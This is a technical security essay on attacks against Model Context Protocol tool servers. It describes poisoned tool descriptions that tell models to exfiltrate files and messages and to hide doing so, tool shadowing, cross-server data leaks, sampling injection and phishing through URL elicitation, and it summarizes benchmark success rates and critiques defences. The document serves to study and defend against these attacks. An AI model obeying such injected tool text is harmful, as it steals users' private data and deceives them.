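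Invariant Labs, a security company, described tool poisoning in April 2025. *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems* (Willison, 2025) gives a simplified version of the company's example, a tool that adds two numbers and steals a file through an extra parameter. The tool's description instructs the model to fill that parameter with a private configuration file and not to mention it. Huang and colleagues later tried a similar tool on Cursor.

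Invariant's next demonstration used two servers. One connected the user's WhatsApp account, and the other provided a fact of the day. The second server later replaced its harmless tool definition with one containing instructions for the model to redirect outgoing WhatsApp messages to the attacker and attach the user's message history. Cursor's approval dialog included the stolen messages, but a long run of spaces pushed them off the screen, and Cursor hid horizontal scrollbars by default.

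The instruction can also be in a parameter's description. *Tool Metadata Poisoning*, an essay by a developer who proposes a defence, gives the example of a weather tool with an extra parameter whose description suggests including the user's recent messages for a more accurate forecast. A scanner that reads only the tool's `description` field would miss it.

The security company Trail of Bits calls this attack line jumping because the tool's description influences the model before anyone calls a tool. Trail of Bits' *Model Context Protocol* describes the result as a complete bypass of human control. That claim is too strong for a host that asks the user before every call, since the model still has to make a call to read the file or send the message. But the approval prompt may name a tool the user knows and trusts, so she has little reason to suspect the weather service.

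There is little evidence on how often published servers contain such text. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) cites a scan that found tool poisoning in 5.5 percent of 83 randomly chosen servers. That is four or five servers, so the true share could be from about 1 to 13 percent.

### The MCPTox benchmark

In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) measured how often models obey poisoned tool descriptions. They took 353 real tools from 45 public MCP servers, used language models to write poisoned tools, and checked the results by hand. In each test, a model received one server's real tools, one poisoned tool and a harmless request from a user. The attack succeeded if the model called a real tool to do what the poisoned description instructed. The model never had to run the poisoned tool, so a host that restricts only unfamiliar tools would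 not have stopped the attack.

The table shows the three kinds of attack, with success rates for two of the models in the basic version of the test.

| Attack | Example | o1-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user asks for what the poisoned tool claims to do | Asked for the time, the model reads a private key | 43.6% | 25.9% |
| The user asks for something else, and the poisoned text adds a step | Asked to create a file, the model first reads a private key | 56.7% | 42.2% |
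| The poisoned text changes the arguments of a real tool | The model sends an email to the wrong recipient | 90.2% | 47.7% |

Changing the arguments was the most effective attack on 18 of the 20 model settings. A good approval dialog is also more likely to expose this attack than the others, because the wrong recipient appears in the call.

Averaged over all versions of the test, attack success rates ranged from 5.1 percent for Qwen3-14b with reasoning off to 72.8 percent for o1-mini. Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. Their figures support this more clearly for reasoning than for size. Turning on reasoning raised the rate for all four sizes of Qwen3 they tested, for example from 23.7 to 58.5 percent for the 32-billion-parameter model. But the 235-billion-parameter model had a lower rate than the 32-billion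 one in both modes.

No model refused more than 3 percent of the attacks. Most failed attacks therefore failed for other reasons, such as the model doing what the user had asked instead. The user is then safe, but gets no warning that she has connected a hostile server.

The benchmark records the tool calls a model proposes, but it includes no host that might block them or user who might refuse them. Its attacks are fixed, and a determined attacker could improve them. Its size is also uncertain. The preprint reports 1,312 test cases, but its figures for the three kinds of attack add up to 1,497. The version that Wang, Gao and colleagues published as *MCPTox* in 2026 reports 1,348.

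All the models date from mid-2025 or earlier. Inspect Evals' *MCPTox* lists a port of the benchmark that makes it easier to test newer ones, but it gives no scores. The low injection rates reported for newer models can't substitute for those scores, because they come largely from attacks planted in emails, files and web pages. When Wang and colleagues copied attacks written for tool results into tool descriptions, almost none worked. A command on its own had little effect. An effective description also stated when the command applied and gave a plausible reason for it, as legitimate documentation does. A model trained to resist stray commands in an email may therefore still follow a false rule in a tool's documentation, and the reverse could also be true.

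### How a changed definition reaches the model

Suppose the weather service's definition is honest when the employee approves it at 9:00, and the operator rewrites it at 9:03. MCP permits this because a server's tools may change over time. The client can learn of the change in two ways.

One way a client can detect a changed definition is to fetch the tool list again. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) requires servers to give every tool list a lifetime, `ttlMs`, which is the number of milliseconds the client may treat the list as fresh. If the weather service set it to 300,000 (five minutes), a client that fetched the list at 9:00 could use its stored copy until 9:05 and should fetch a new one when it next needs the list after that. The server may still change its tools before the lifetime runs out.

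A client can also learn of tool changes through notifications. Under Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026), the client has to open a stream and request these notifications, and a server must not send any that the client hasn't requested. If the client has subscribed, the server should notify it when the tool list changes, and the client then treats its stored copy as out of date. The notification indicates only that the list has changed, not how. A client that loses its connection can miss notifications, and according to Model Context Protocol's *subscriptions*, the reference page for the official Python kit, these are not replayed, so a client that subscribes again has to refetch the list.

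The list's lifetime and the change notice solve the problem of out-of-date lists, but neither protects against a dishonest server. The server's operator chooses the lifetime and can leave out the notice, because sending it is recommended (SHOULD) but not required. If the operator sends the notice, the poisoned text reaches the model sooner. The operator can also mark the list "public", which lets a shared gateway store it and serve it to all of the gateway's users.

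None of the July 2026 chapters on tools, caching and subscriptions requires the host to compare the new definition with the old one or to ask the user again. A host that confirms every call will still ask about the next forecast, but it will ask about the call, not the rewritten text. The sample code in Model Context Protocol's *Subscribe to changes*, from the official TypeScript documentation, responds to a notice by fetching the new list and printing the number of tools, which stays the same if the operator has changed only a description.

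The chapter on tools forbids a server to vary its tool list between connections or as a side effect of other requests. A dishonest server can ignore this rule, and even a conforming server may vary the list according to the caller's permissions. The security team and the employee log in with different credentials, so if the team finds nothing wrong with its list, the employee may still get a different one.

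Clients have been slow to close this gap. Willison wrote in April 2025 that some clients showed the description at first but none told users when it changed, and he considered this one of the few parts of the problem that client developers could fix. *ETDI* (2025) explains that clients typically tie an approval to the tool's name or to the session and don't check the full definition again on later calls, so a server can change the definition under the same name and keep the approval. *MCP-38* (March 2026), a catalogue of MCP threats, reports that clients still don't alert users to changed definitions.

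### Changed behaviour behind the same definition

A server can also become malicious without changing its tool definitions. *MCP-38* puts this in the same category as a swapped description, along with new code behind an old interface, a compromised software dependency and a redirected network address. The difference between changed definitions and changed code matters for defence because a client can compare the definition it receives with an earlier copy, but it never receives the server's code.

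The package postmark-mcp, an MCP server for sending email, became the best-known case in September 2025. *TrustShiftProbe* (Rostamzadeh, Narula et al., 2026) cites the security company Koi's finding that the package behaved properly through fifteen releases before an update began sending message data to an unauthorised destination. A mail server can do this without changing its tool definitions. It sends the message the user requested and also sends a copy from the server's side, which neither reaches the model nor appears in the approval dialog.

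Rostamzadeh and colleagues also mention a flaw in Cursor called MCPoison. Once a user had approved a server configuration, Cursor kept trusting it even after someone changed the program it launched. In this case the host could have detected the change, because the launch command was in its own configuration.

### TrustShiftProbe

Rostamzadeh and colleagues tested how models respond when a server answers correctly for a set number of calls and then starts altering its results, while its descriptions, schemas and permissions stay the same. The 360 tasks combine nine kinds of alteration with four areas of work, such as financial analysis and code repositories. An attack succeeds if the agent gives the false value in its final answer without flagging it. The researchers counted only sessions in which the agent received altered data.

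Attacks succeeded in 69.5 percent of those sessions on average, from 60.2 percent for GPT-5 to 74.1 percent for GPT-4.1. The rate for Claude Opus 4.8, one of the newer models, was 70.9 percent. Success depended more on the kind of attack than on the model. Returning real data about the wrong company or repository worked about 90 percent of the time. Attempts to make the agent access secrets outside its task in a single step succeeded in 5 to 11 percent of sessions, depending on the model. The models had evidently learned to resist some instructions in tool results, but they had not learned to question the information those results contained.

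The average needs careful interpretation, however, because in one of the nine attacks the server simply stops returning data. This "succeeded" almost every time, as it would against any agent with no other source. Rostamzadeh and colleagues attribute the high rates to the trust built up during the honest phase. But they report no results for a server that is dishonest from the first call, so the experiment can't separate the effect of earlier honesty from a general tendency to believe plausible data. For example, an agent that receives the wrong company's share price may be unable to detect the error even on the first call.

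Their defence, SHIELD, sits between agent and server. It learns what a server's normal results look like from the early calls and blocks later ones that differ too much, for example because a field is missing or a number is far outside its usual range. SHIELD lowered the average attack success rate to 42.7 percent. It worked well for browsing tasks, where the rate fell from 70.6 to 26.8 percent, but barely helped with code repositories, where it fell from 70.0 to 64.7 percent. It missed most attacks that returned a result for the wrong company, because those results look normal.

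SHIELD also depends on the attacker having been honest long enough to provide a baseline, and a server that shifts its figures slowly could stay within the limits. SHIELD wrongly flagged 7.7 percent of honest results, which would mean about 15 false alarms a day for an agent that makes 200 daily calls to honest servers. All the tasks were lookups, so the study doesn't show how often false data would lead an agent to make a payment or delete something.

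### Pinning a definition

A host can detect changed tool definitions by storing a hash of each one the user approves. A hash is a short value computed from the text, and it changes if even one character of the text does. *Tool Metadata Poisoning* describes the steps.

1. The client takes the fields that describe what the tool does, including the description, both schemas and the annotations.
2. It puts them in a standard form, so that a server can reorder the fields without causing a mismatch.
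3. It computes the hash, which the host stores with the user's approval.
4. Each time the client fetches the list, it repeats the calculation and compares the results.
5. If they differ, the host keeps the new definition from the model until someone has reviewed it.

The essay's own scheme compares a definition with a fingerprint that the publisher has signed, which adds evidence of who wrote it. Without signatures, a host can rely on the first version it receives, an approach called trust on first use. Trail of Bits offers this in mcp-context-protector, a free program that runs between the client and the server. It records the server's configuration at first use and blocks later changes until someone approves them by hand. It also replaces invisible control characters, which can hide text from a person reading a description in a terminal but not from the model.

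| What happens | Does a pinned definition catch it? |
|---|---|
| The operator adds an instruction to an approved description | Yes |
| The operator adds a parameter that asks for recent messages | Yes, if the fingerprint covers the schema |
| The description was already poisoned when the user approved it | No |
| An update copies every email to a stranger, with the same definition | No |
| The server returns a false forecast | No |
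| The operator changes only the tool's icon | Not in the essay's scheme, which leaves icons out |
| An honest developer corrects a spelling mistake | Yes, as a false alarm |

For a local server, the host could fingerprint the software package as well as the definition. This would have stopped the bad release of postmark-mcp from running until someone approved it, though the reviewer would still have had to find the problem in the code. Security fixes would also have to wait for approval. A remote server's operator can replace the code at any time, and the client has no package to fingerprint.

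The main drawback of pinning is that honest updates also cause mismatches. Suppose a company uses ten servers with 20 tools each, and honest developers edit every definition four times a year. That makes 800 mismatches a year, or about three every working day, and perhaps one of them is malicious. Reviewers are unlikely to catch it, given that people in Anthropic's test refused only 14 percent of plainly dangerous commands. The malicious change may also look harmless. In one of the essay's examples, the description of a document search tool gains an instruction to include the full text of each document instead of a summary, which reads like an improvement.

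A host can reduce this burden. If each server's developers release their edits together, the company has 40 updates to review instead of 800 mismatches, and an administrator can review each update once for the whole company. Showing only the words that changed shortens the review. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* grades changes to tool schemas by severity, which would let a reviewer check a new parameter before a reordered list. Severity is harder to judge for a description, because one added sentence can contain the whole attack.

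A host doesn't always need to block a tool whose definition has changed. If only the description's wording has changed, the host can keep giving the model the approved version while someone reads the new one. This doesn't work if the schema has changed too, since calls in the old format may fail.

### An open question for the project

The Model Context Protocol project has a Security Interest Group, which examines security topics and passes them to the groups that write proposals. Its charter includes changes after approval in the group's scope, but leaves open whether a change to a tool, its schema or its behaviour should count as an ordinary new version, a reason to ask for approval again, or a security event. The July 2026 revision didn't settle this.

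The project could require hosts to withhold a changed tool definition from the model until the user, or an administrator acting for her, has accepted it. This would add nothing to the protocol's messages, because the client already receives the full text of the definitions each time it fetches the tool list. As with consent prompts, the rule would work best if the official SDKs also applied it by default.

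## Several tool servers sharing one agent's context

Even if a host pins every tool definition, it still puts the definitions and results from all its servers into one context for the model. A definition from one server can therefore affect how the model uses another server's tools.

### Separate connections, one context

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) separates servers at the connection level. Each client communicates with exactly one server, so a weather server, for example, has no channel to a company's mail server and can't read what the mail server sends to the host. The MCP architecture page says servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into each other. But it also says users should be able to combine servers seamlessly, and it makes the host responsible for aggregating context across its clients.

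Tool servers are no longer separated from one another once the host combines their context, because the model can then copy anything in the shared context into a call to any server.

Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) describes an attack that defeats the principle without breaking into any connection. A server uses its tool description to instruct the model to send it the whole conversation so far when the user types a chosen phrase, such as "thank you".

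### Two tools with similar names

The Model Context Protocol chapter on tools calls for unique tool names only within a single server, so two servers may each offer a tool called `search`. A client that combines tools from both SHOULD distinguish them, for example by adding a server identifier to each name. It SHOULD NOT rely on the name a server gives itself for this, since another server can use the same one.

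Tool names sometimes clash by accident. A user who wanted to work with GitHub code and Obsidian notes together reported in *MCP Tools Name Collision Causing Cross-Service Tool Call Failures*, a post on Cursor's forum, that the only workaround was to give up one of the servers. In the code editor Zed, requests failed when two servers registered the same tool name. Fenner's *agent*, a change to Zed's code, fixed this by adding the server's name as a prefix, but the interface still showed the tool name without the prefix.

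A dishonest operator can cause a name clash on purpose. Suppose the weather service adds a tool called `send_message`, which is also the name of the mail server's sending tool. The employee asks her assistant to email a client, and the call goes to the weather service. The approval dialog shows the expected tool name, the right recipient and the right text. Unless it also names the server, she can't tell that her email is going to the weather service.

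A prefix keeps the host from confusing two tools with the same name, but the model can still choose the wrong one. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes one imitation that adds a version suffix to the real tool's name and another that copies the real tool's description and adds a line of praise. The host is unlikely to correct the model's choice. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) found that hosts run the tool the model returns without independently verifying its identity or parameters.

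Imitation may still be uncommon. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) drew 400 servers at random from a registry census of 24,135 and got 195 of them running. Among their 2,766 tools, no two from different authors had nearly the same description. This is good evidence against mass copying but weaker evidence against targeted imitation, because a sample that small would seldom include both a server and its one imitator, and two tools can share a name while their descriptions differ.

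### One server's description and another server's tool

Tool shadowing is an attack in which one server's tool description changes how the model uses a tool from another server. The standard example is the April 2025 WhatsApp demonstration mentioned earlier. The table follows the account in Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025).

| Step | What happens | What the user can see |
|---|---|---|
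| 1 | The user connects a WhatsApp server and a server that offers a fact of the day, and approves the fact tool. | A harmless description |
| 2 | The second time the fact server starts, it sends a different description for the same tool. | Nothing |
| 3 | The assistant lists the user's chats, and the host adds them to the context. | The chats she asked for |
| 4 | The user asks the assistant to send a short greeting. Following the new description, the model fills in the attacker's number and adds the chats after the greeting. | Nothing yet |
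| 5 | The host asks her to confirm a call to WhatsApp's sending tool. | An unfamiliar phone number and the greeting, with the rest off the screen |
| 6 | She approves, and the WhatsApp server sends the message. | A message sent from her own account |

The model never called the fact tool, and the two servers never exchanged a message. MCP's separation of connections held throughout. A sandbox around the fact server wouldn't have helped either, because the chats left through WhatsApp, which the user had connected for sending messages. The new description presented the redirection as a technical requirement and included an instruction not to mention it.

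The demonstration shows that the attack is possible in a real product, but Invariant Labs gave no success rate, and the client it tested is more than a year old.

In a second experiment, Invariant Labs used no malicious server. The attacker sent the user a WhatsApp message containing instructions, and when the assistant listed her chats, it leaked her contacts. This attack was harder because the first version failed, and the researchers had to disguise the message as part of the WhatsApp server's own data. They suggest that models may give tool results less authority than tool descriptions.

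Shadowing can also corrupt information. *Les Dissonances* (2025) describes malicious tools that get the model to run them just before or after another tool. From those positions, a tool can collect the other tool's data or alter what the agent does with it. It can also keep the other tool from running, which a business might want to do to a competitor's tool.

### Data that enters through one server and leaves through another

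Data can leak between servers even when no server is malicious. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) divides such an attack into three phases. First, a tool fetches outside text, such as a social media post, that contains instructions. The model follows them and uses a second tool to read private data, such as a configuration file with passwords. It then uses a third tool to send that data to the attacker.

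Willison calls the three abilities behind this attack the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The Model Context Protocol maintainers use his term in their post on annotations and conclude that risk is "a property of the session, not of any single server". For example, whether a tool that searches email is safe depends on what else the agent can do.

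Zhao and colleagues built ten chains from popular tools, nine of which combined tools from different servers, and ran each chain ten times in Cursor with automatic approval. Data leaked in 36 of the 100 runs, and nine chains leaked data at least once. The chain that never leaked data joined a web scraper, a work planner and a tool for naming music collections. The researchers think the model was unlikely to use three unrelated tools together.

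They then ran one chain with seven models and five clients. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each resisted all 75 attempts, while DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked data in most runs. The attacks used only three fixed prompts, though, so the results provide little evidence about adaptive attackers.

### Ten approvals and 36 combinations

Suppose a user connects ten servers. Four read private data, three bring in outside text, and three can send data out. She approves each server separately, and each approval is reasonable. For example, a calendar server should be able to read her calendar, and a chat server should be able to send messages.

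An attack needs one server of each kind, so there are 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 possible combinations. No approval prompt described any of them. If she approves a fourth server that can send data out, there are 4 × 3 × 4 = 48, or 12 more.

The count of 36 combinations shows why a review of one server at a time can find nothing wrong. It doesn't measure risk, because an attacker needs only one working combination and all 36 share the same few servers. Disconnecting the three servers that bring in outside text would remove all 36.

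In a census of 1,360 public servers, Zhao and colleagues found 128 that bring in outside text, 155 that read private data and 96 that send data out. (The first two totals each differ by one from the sum of the paper's subtotals.) Only two servers did all three, but there are about 1.9 million ways to combine one server of each kind.

The count of two is probably too low, because the census includes 54 communication and email servers but counts only three of them as bringing in outside text, although strangers can write to almost any mailbox. The employee's mail server has all three abilities: it reads her private mail, returns text from strangers and sends messages. The WhatsApp server in Invariant's second experiment also had all three. Separating such a server from the others won't stop an attack that uses only that server's tools.

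### Maloyan and Namiot's measurements

Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Breaking the Protocol*, tried to measure how much MCP adds to the danger of attack. They ran 847 attack scenarios on agents built with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. In the test condition, the agents used tools through MCP servers for files, code repositories, databases and Slack, with a malicious server also connected. In the baseline, the agents called equivalent tools directly as functions. Both conditions had the same tool behaviour, injected text, prompting and network delay.

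| Attack | Success with direct function calls | Success through MCP | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in retrieved content | 31.2% | 47.8% | 16.6 |
| Manipulated tool responses | 28.4% | 52.1% | 23.7 |
| Spread from one server to another | 19.7% | 61.3% | 41.6 |
| Injection through sampling | No equivalent | 67.2% | None |
| Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% | 26.4 |

They also varied the number of servers, one of which the attacker controlled. Attacks succeeded 47.8 percent of the time with one server, 58.4 percent with two, 67.1 percent with three and 78.3 percent with five. With five servers, the attack also compromised the operation of other servers 72.4 percent of the time, up from 34.2 percent with two.

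The comparison is fair in design because it changes the integration and holds the attacks and tools constant. But a model receives only text under either integration, and an agent that calls functions directly also puts all its tools in one context. If both groups of agents received the same definitions and injected text, it is unclear why MCP would double the attack success rate. Maloyan and Namiot don't isolate what changed in the model's context. Their MCP wrappers may have formatted the text differently, in which case another host could get a different result.

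The reported results also warrant caution. The abstract reports that MCP raises attack success by 23 to 41 percent, but these are percentage points, and the range leaves out the row with a 16.6-point increase. No single weighting of the three comparable rows reproduces both reported overall rates. The attack rates have no confidence intervals, and the models date from 2024.

The test with different numbers of servers has no baseline without MCP, so it can't show that the protocol caused the increase. More tools might make any agent easier to attack. The increase still fits the argument about combinations, and it matters more than its cause to a user deciding whether to add a fifth server. The exact rates probably don't apply to current models.

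The March 2025 text of the specification already included the principle that servers should not see into each other, according to the copy on uithub, so Maloyan and Namiot go too far when they say that the specification defines no isolation boundaries. They are right, more narrowly, that it has no rule on which data a host may pass from one server to another and doesn't require the host to track where text came from.

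### What separation costs

Maloyan and Namiot also measured what happens when a host restricts the flow of data between servers.

| Restriction | Cross-server attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| The user must approve each flow | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| No flow between servers | 8.7% | 61.8% |

The strict rule stops most of the attacks but also about a third of the tasks. The middle row seems a good compromise only if users review the prompts carefully, and the evidence on approval prompts suggests that most won't. Maloyan and Namiot report the same 8.7 percent for AttestMCP, their proposed extension to the protocol, although its default is the middle option. Telling the agent in its system prompt never to pass data between servers without confirmation reduced attack success only to 47.2 percent.

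A user can strictly separate tool servers today by running the sensitive ones in their own session. The employee could ask one assistant for the meeting date, then type "Lisbon" and the date into a second assistant that has the weather and travel tools but no access to her mail. Neither the weather service's description nor a travel website can then reach her mailbox. But she has to do the copying herself, which is the work she wanted the assistant to do. The separation fails if both assistants share a memory or a folder of files.

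An organisation can divide the work by ability instead. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, GitHub's setup for automated workflows runs its MCP server read-only and sends write operations through a separate job with its own permissions. This also helps with servers that have all three abilities, because the agent that reads the mail doesn't have the sending tool. But someone has to design the second job in advance, so this suits repeated workflows better than requests the employee makes up on the spot.

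Namespacing adds a server prefix to every tool name and has almost no drawback beyond making names longer. It prevents accidental name clashes and makes an imitation easier to spot if the dialog shows the prefix. It does not prevent shadowing, because a description can identify its target by server as well as by tool name, as the one in the WhatsApp demonstration did.

A host can also forbid certain combinations. Under the simplest rule, the host refuses to connect any server that would complete the trifecta. This removes all 36 combinations but leaves the user without one of the three abilities for the whole session. A more flexible rule depends on what has already happened in the session. A commenter quoted in the maintainers' post proposes that once untrusted content has entered a session, the host should either block any action that could send data out or require the user's approval for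 it.

The employee's request shows how disruptive this can be. The search of her mailbox brings both private data and strangers' text into the context. The host would then have to stop the forecast lookup and the flight booking, since both send data to outsiders. If it asks her instead, she gets two prompts for a harmless task. If she had named the city herself, the assistant could have checked the forecast before opening her mail, so whether the task succeeds can depend on the order of the steps.

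The host also needs accurate information about what each tool can do, and a dishonest server can mislabel its tools. A rule aimed at data theft also leaves other damage possible. A poisoned description from the weather service could still get the model to delete the employee's mail, which doesn't require sending anything to the attacker.

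## Requests that run from server to client: sampling and elicitation

In an ordinary tool call, the host sends a request and the server responds. Three MCP features reverse this. Sampling lets a server send the host's model a prompt that the server supplies and receive the response. Elicitation lets a server send the user a question. Roots lets a server request a list of the directories or files the server should work on from the host. The project deprecated sampling and roots in July 2026 but kept elicitation.

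### A prompt written by the server

Suppose the company's mail server offers a tool that summarizes long email threads. Sampling lets the tool's developers use the employee's assistant to write the summaries, instead of setting up an account with a model provider and paying for them. Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* (2026) describes the exchange.

1. The client calls the summary tool.
2. The server replies that it needs a completion. It supplies the prompt and a maximum length, and may suggest a model.
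3. The host shows the employee the prompt, which she can edit or refuse.
4. The host runs the prompt on its own model, at her expense or her company's.
5. The host shows her the answer, which she can also edit or refuse.
6. The client repeats the original call with the answer attached, and the server finishes the task.

The review at step 3 lets her catch instructions that have nothing to do with a summary, and the review at step 5 lets her stop private data from going back to the server. Both reviews are only recommended (SHOULD), and so are limits on how often a server may ask.

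A server can also send tool definitions with its prompt. These definitions don't have to appear in the server's tool list, so a host that pins the list won't check them. When the model proposes tool calls, the server runs them and returns the results in another sampling request. The specification's example, comparing the weather in Paris and London, needs two completions, and its diagram shows four user approvals. At that rate, a task with ten completions would need 20 approvals, and people refuse less often as approval requests increase.

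In sampling, the model also receives the server's prompt labelled as the user's words, because the message format has only two roles, "user" and "assistant". Training a model to obey its user over outside text can't help against a prompt labelled this way.

The information a model can reveal depends on the context the host adds to the server's request. By default the host adds nothing, so the model sees only what the server sent. A server may set the `includeContext` field to `allServers` to request context from every connected server, which contradicts the principle that servers should not see into each other. Clients may ignore the field, and the project deprecated this setting in November 2025.

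### Unit 42's demonstrations

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested what a malicious server could do with sampling. The researchers added a tool called `code_summarizer` to one of Anthropic's demonstration servers. They connected the server to a widely used but unnamed coding assistant and asked it to summarize a source file. The tool sent the assistant's model a normal request for a summary with extra instructions at the end.

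| What the server added | What happened | What the user saw |
|---|---|---|
| A request for a fictional story | The model wrote about 1,000 extra words at the user's expense | Only the summary |
| An instruction for the model to repeat in its answer | The instruction entered the conversation, and the assistant answered later questions in pirate speak | The summary, then the odd replies |
| A request to use a file-writing tool | The assistant wrote a file that the user hadn't asked for | A mention of the file, inside the summary |

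The story stayed hidden because this assistant condensed the tool's output before displaying it. The user could have found the story only by expanding the raw output, and Unit 42 acknowledges that other hosts may show more. The researchers tested one product on one task and report no success rates. They don't say whether the assistant showed the user the server's prompt before running it, so it is unclear whether a review at step 3 would have exposed the extra instructions. The malicious server supplied the file-writing tool, although another connected server could have provided one.

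Of the three attacks, only quota theft clearly depends on sampling. A dishonest server could attempt the other two with an ordinary tool result, so a host that drops sampling still needs defences against poisoned tool results.

### Why the project deprecated sampling

SEP-2577, dated 14 April 2026 in the Model Context Protocol index of proposals, deprecated roots, sampling and logging. The protocol's contributors chose these features because few developers used them and supporting them took a lot of work. Few clients had implemented sampling since its introduction in November 2024. The proposal attributes this partly to sampling's complexity, since a correct implementation needs human approval, logic for choosing a model, security measures and support for repeated tool calls. Servers could instead call a model provider directly.

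The proposal discusses security only in a later part. It calls sampling the most security-sensitive of the three features, because a server can use sampling for prompt injection and data theft, and claims that deprecation has a net positive effect.

Roots had a different weakness, in that servers don't have to respect them. A host could tell a local server to work in a folder called `reports`, but the specification treats this only as information. The server could still read the employee's other files unless a sandbox stopped it, and the list of roots gave it some idea of where to look. The project now recommends passing paths as ordinary tool arguments. The employee can at least see these in an approval dialog, but they don't confine the server either.

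Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* makes sampling eligible for removal in the first revision released on or after 28 July 2027, though the Core Maintainers may decide to remove it later. A host can opt out of sampling before then, because servers must not send sampling requests to a client that hasn't declared support for them.

### Whether a direct call is safer

*Sampling*, a page in the Model Context Protocol's official TypeScript documentation, tells server developers to call a model provider from their own code with their own API key. This changes who pays for the completion and who receives the data.

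| | Sampling | Direct call by the server |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The user or her company | The operator, or the user if the server runs on her key |
| Who chooses the model | The host | The server's developer |
| Which provider receives the prompt | The one the host uses | One that the host may never learn about |
| What the user can review | The prompt and the answer, if the host shows them | The tool call and its final result |

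In the thread summary example, sampling sends the emails to a model that the employee's company has already chosen, possibly under a contract that restricts what the provider does with them. A direct call sends them to whichever provider the server's developers picked, and MCP's messages don't have to identify that provider. This hardly matters when the company runs the mail server, because it can choose the provider there too, but it matters more with a stranger's server, such as one that summarizes contracts.

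Sampling never prevented a dishonest operator from forwarding the contract, since the server receives it in the tool call. It did let honest operators use a model without sending the text to another company, an option they lose with the direct call.

A free local server that runs on the employee's laptop can't safely include its developer's private API key, so the employee may have to supply her own. A dishonest server could then run up her bill, much as Unit 42's server did, and could also copy the key.

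On balance, removing sampling should help users who connect servers they have no reason to trust, because it closes one way for those servers to use their model and quota. The benefit is small if few clients supported sampling. But the Model Context Protocol proposal's claim that "no new security concerns are introduced by deprecation" is too strong, since the proposal doesn't address where an honest server's data will go instead.

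### Answering a call with a request for input

Until July 2026, a server could send its own requests to the client. The new revision replaces these with multi round-trip requests, the pattern described earlier for the seat preference. The server returns a result marked `input_required`, and the client repeats the call with the answers. One result can contain several questions, so a server can request confirmation from the user and a completion from the model at the same time.

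The main reason for the change was that the old requests needed a connection to stay open while the user thought, which made large remote services expensive to run. According to the Model Context Protocol proposal for the new pattern, adoption of elicitation, sampling and roots was very low or blocked for many remote servers.

The new pattern also limits when servers can make requests. Earlier revisions only recommended that servers tie their requests to something the client had started. Model Context Protocol's *Require Server requests to be associated with a Client request* (2026) proposed the binding rule that the July revision adopted. The message format now supports this rule by letting a server attach questions only to its reply to a tool call, a resource read or a request for a prompt template. Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated features* explains that the official Python SDK returns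 an error if a server's code tries to send a sampling request on its own over a new connection. A weather service that the employee has connected but never uses therefore can't interrupt her with a question.

The maintainers' release-candidate post claims that a user is "never prompted out of nowhere" and that every elicitation traces back to something "they (or their agent)" started. The words in parentheses weaken the claim considerably. If a stranger's email induces the model to call the weather tool, and the host runs the call without asking, the weather service may then send the employee a question that, to her, comes out of nowhere.

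The rule also doesn't restrict what a server may ask about, so a server that receives the word "Lisbon" may ask for the employee's job title. The rule would also have allowed Unit 42's attacks, because each began with a summary the user had requested.

The rule also does not limit repetition. Servers may return `input_required` repeatedly until they have what they need. Körbächer (2026), in *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests*, points out that nothing in the protocol stops a server from doing this forever, and advises server developers to count the rounds and stop at a limit. A dishonest operator won't set a limit, so the host should also keep count. The host can stop responding at any point, because servers must not assume that a client will answer or retry.

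### What a server may ask the user

Elicitation is useful for confirming actions with the user. The database company Supabase plans to have its tools confirm the cost of a new project before creating it, and ask before running a query that would delete data, according to a statement in the Model Context Protocol release post. The server's developers know which operations are expensive or irreversible, so they can often choose a better moment to ask than the host can.

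In form mode, the server sends a message and a list of fields, which may hold text, numbers, yes-or-no answers or choices from a list. The user can accept, decline, or dismiss the form without deciding. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) requires clients to offer clear ways to decline and cancel, and to let users review and change their answers before sending them. But the server may supply default answers, and clients that support defaults SHOULD fill them in. A user who submits the form without changing the defaults sends answers that the server's developers chose.

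Servers MUST NOT use a form to request passwords, API keys, access tokens or payment credentials. The Model Context Protocol chapter defines sensitive information as secrets and credentials that grant access or authorize transactions, so the ban doesn't cover a date of birth or a medical condition. The chapter explicitly leaves names and email addresses to the server's discretion.

This ban has the same flaw as the rule that servers must sanitize their outputs, since it relies on compliance from the party that would break it. Clients SHOULD check answers against the form's schema, but a password is a valid answer in a text field. A host could block fields with names like "password", but a dishonest operator could call the field something else. A plain warning above every form, telling users never to enter a password there, would be harder to get around. It would work because honest servers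 have no reason to ask for one in a form.

### Sending the user to a web address

When a server needs a secret, it must use URL mode, which sends the user to a web page. The user might enter a card number there or log in to another company's service. The secret goes directly from the user's browser to the website, so neither the client nor the model receives it.

The client MUST show the user the full address and get her consent before opening it, and MUST NOT fetch anything from it beforehand. It SHOULD highlight the domain so that she can more easily spot an address that merely contains a familiar name. If she agrees, the client returns `accept`, which means only that she consented to open the page, not that she completed anything there.

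Barbettini and Dawson, who proposed the mode, wrote of directing users to "trusted URLs". In an open ecosystem the server's operator picks the address, and a dishonest operator can send users to a copy of a bank's login page. The privacy rule then hurts the user, because the client MUST open the page in a way that prevents both the client and the model from inspecting the content, so the host can't notice that the page is a fake. The employee can rely only on the address and any protection her browser offers.

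URL mode can also be exploited when the server is honest. The Model Context Protocol chapter describes an attack that applies when, for example, a travel server needs access to a user's calendar.

1. The attacker, an ordinary customer of the travel server, starts a call that needs calendar access.
2. The server gives the attacker's client a link for granting it.
3. The attacker doesn't open the link, but gets another customer to open it.
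4. She grants access, believing that she is connecting her own account.
5. The server attaches her calendar to the attacker's account.
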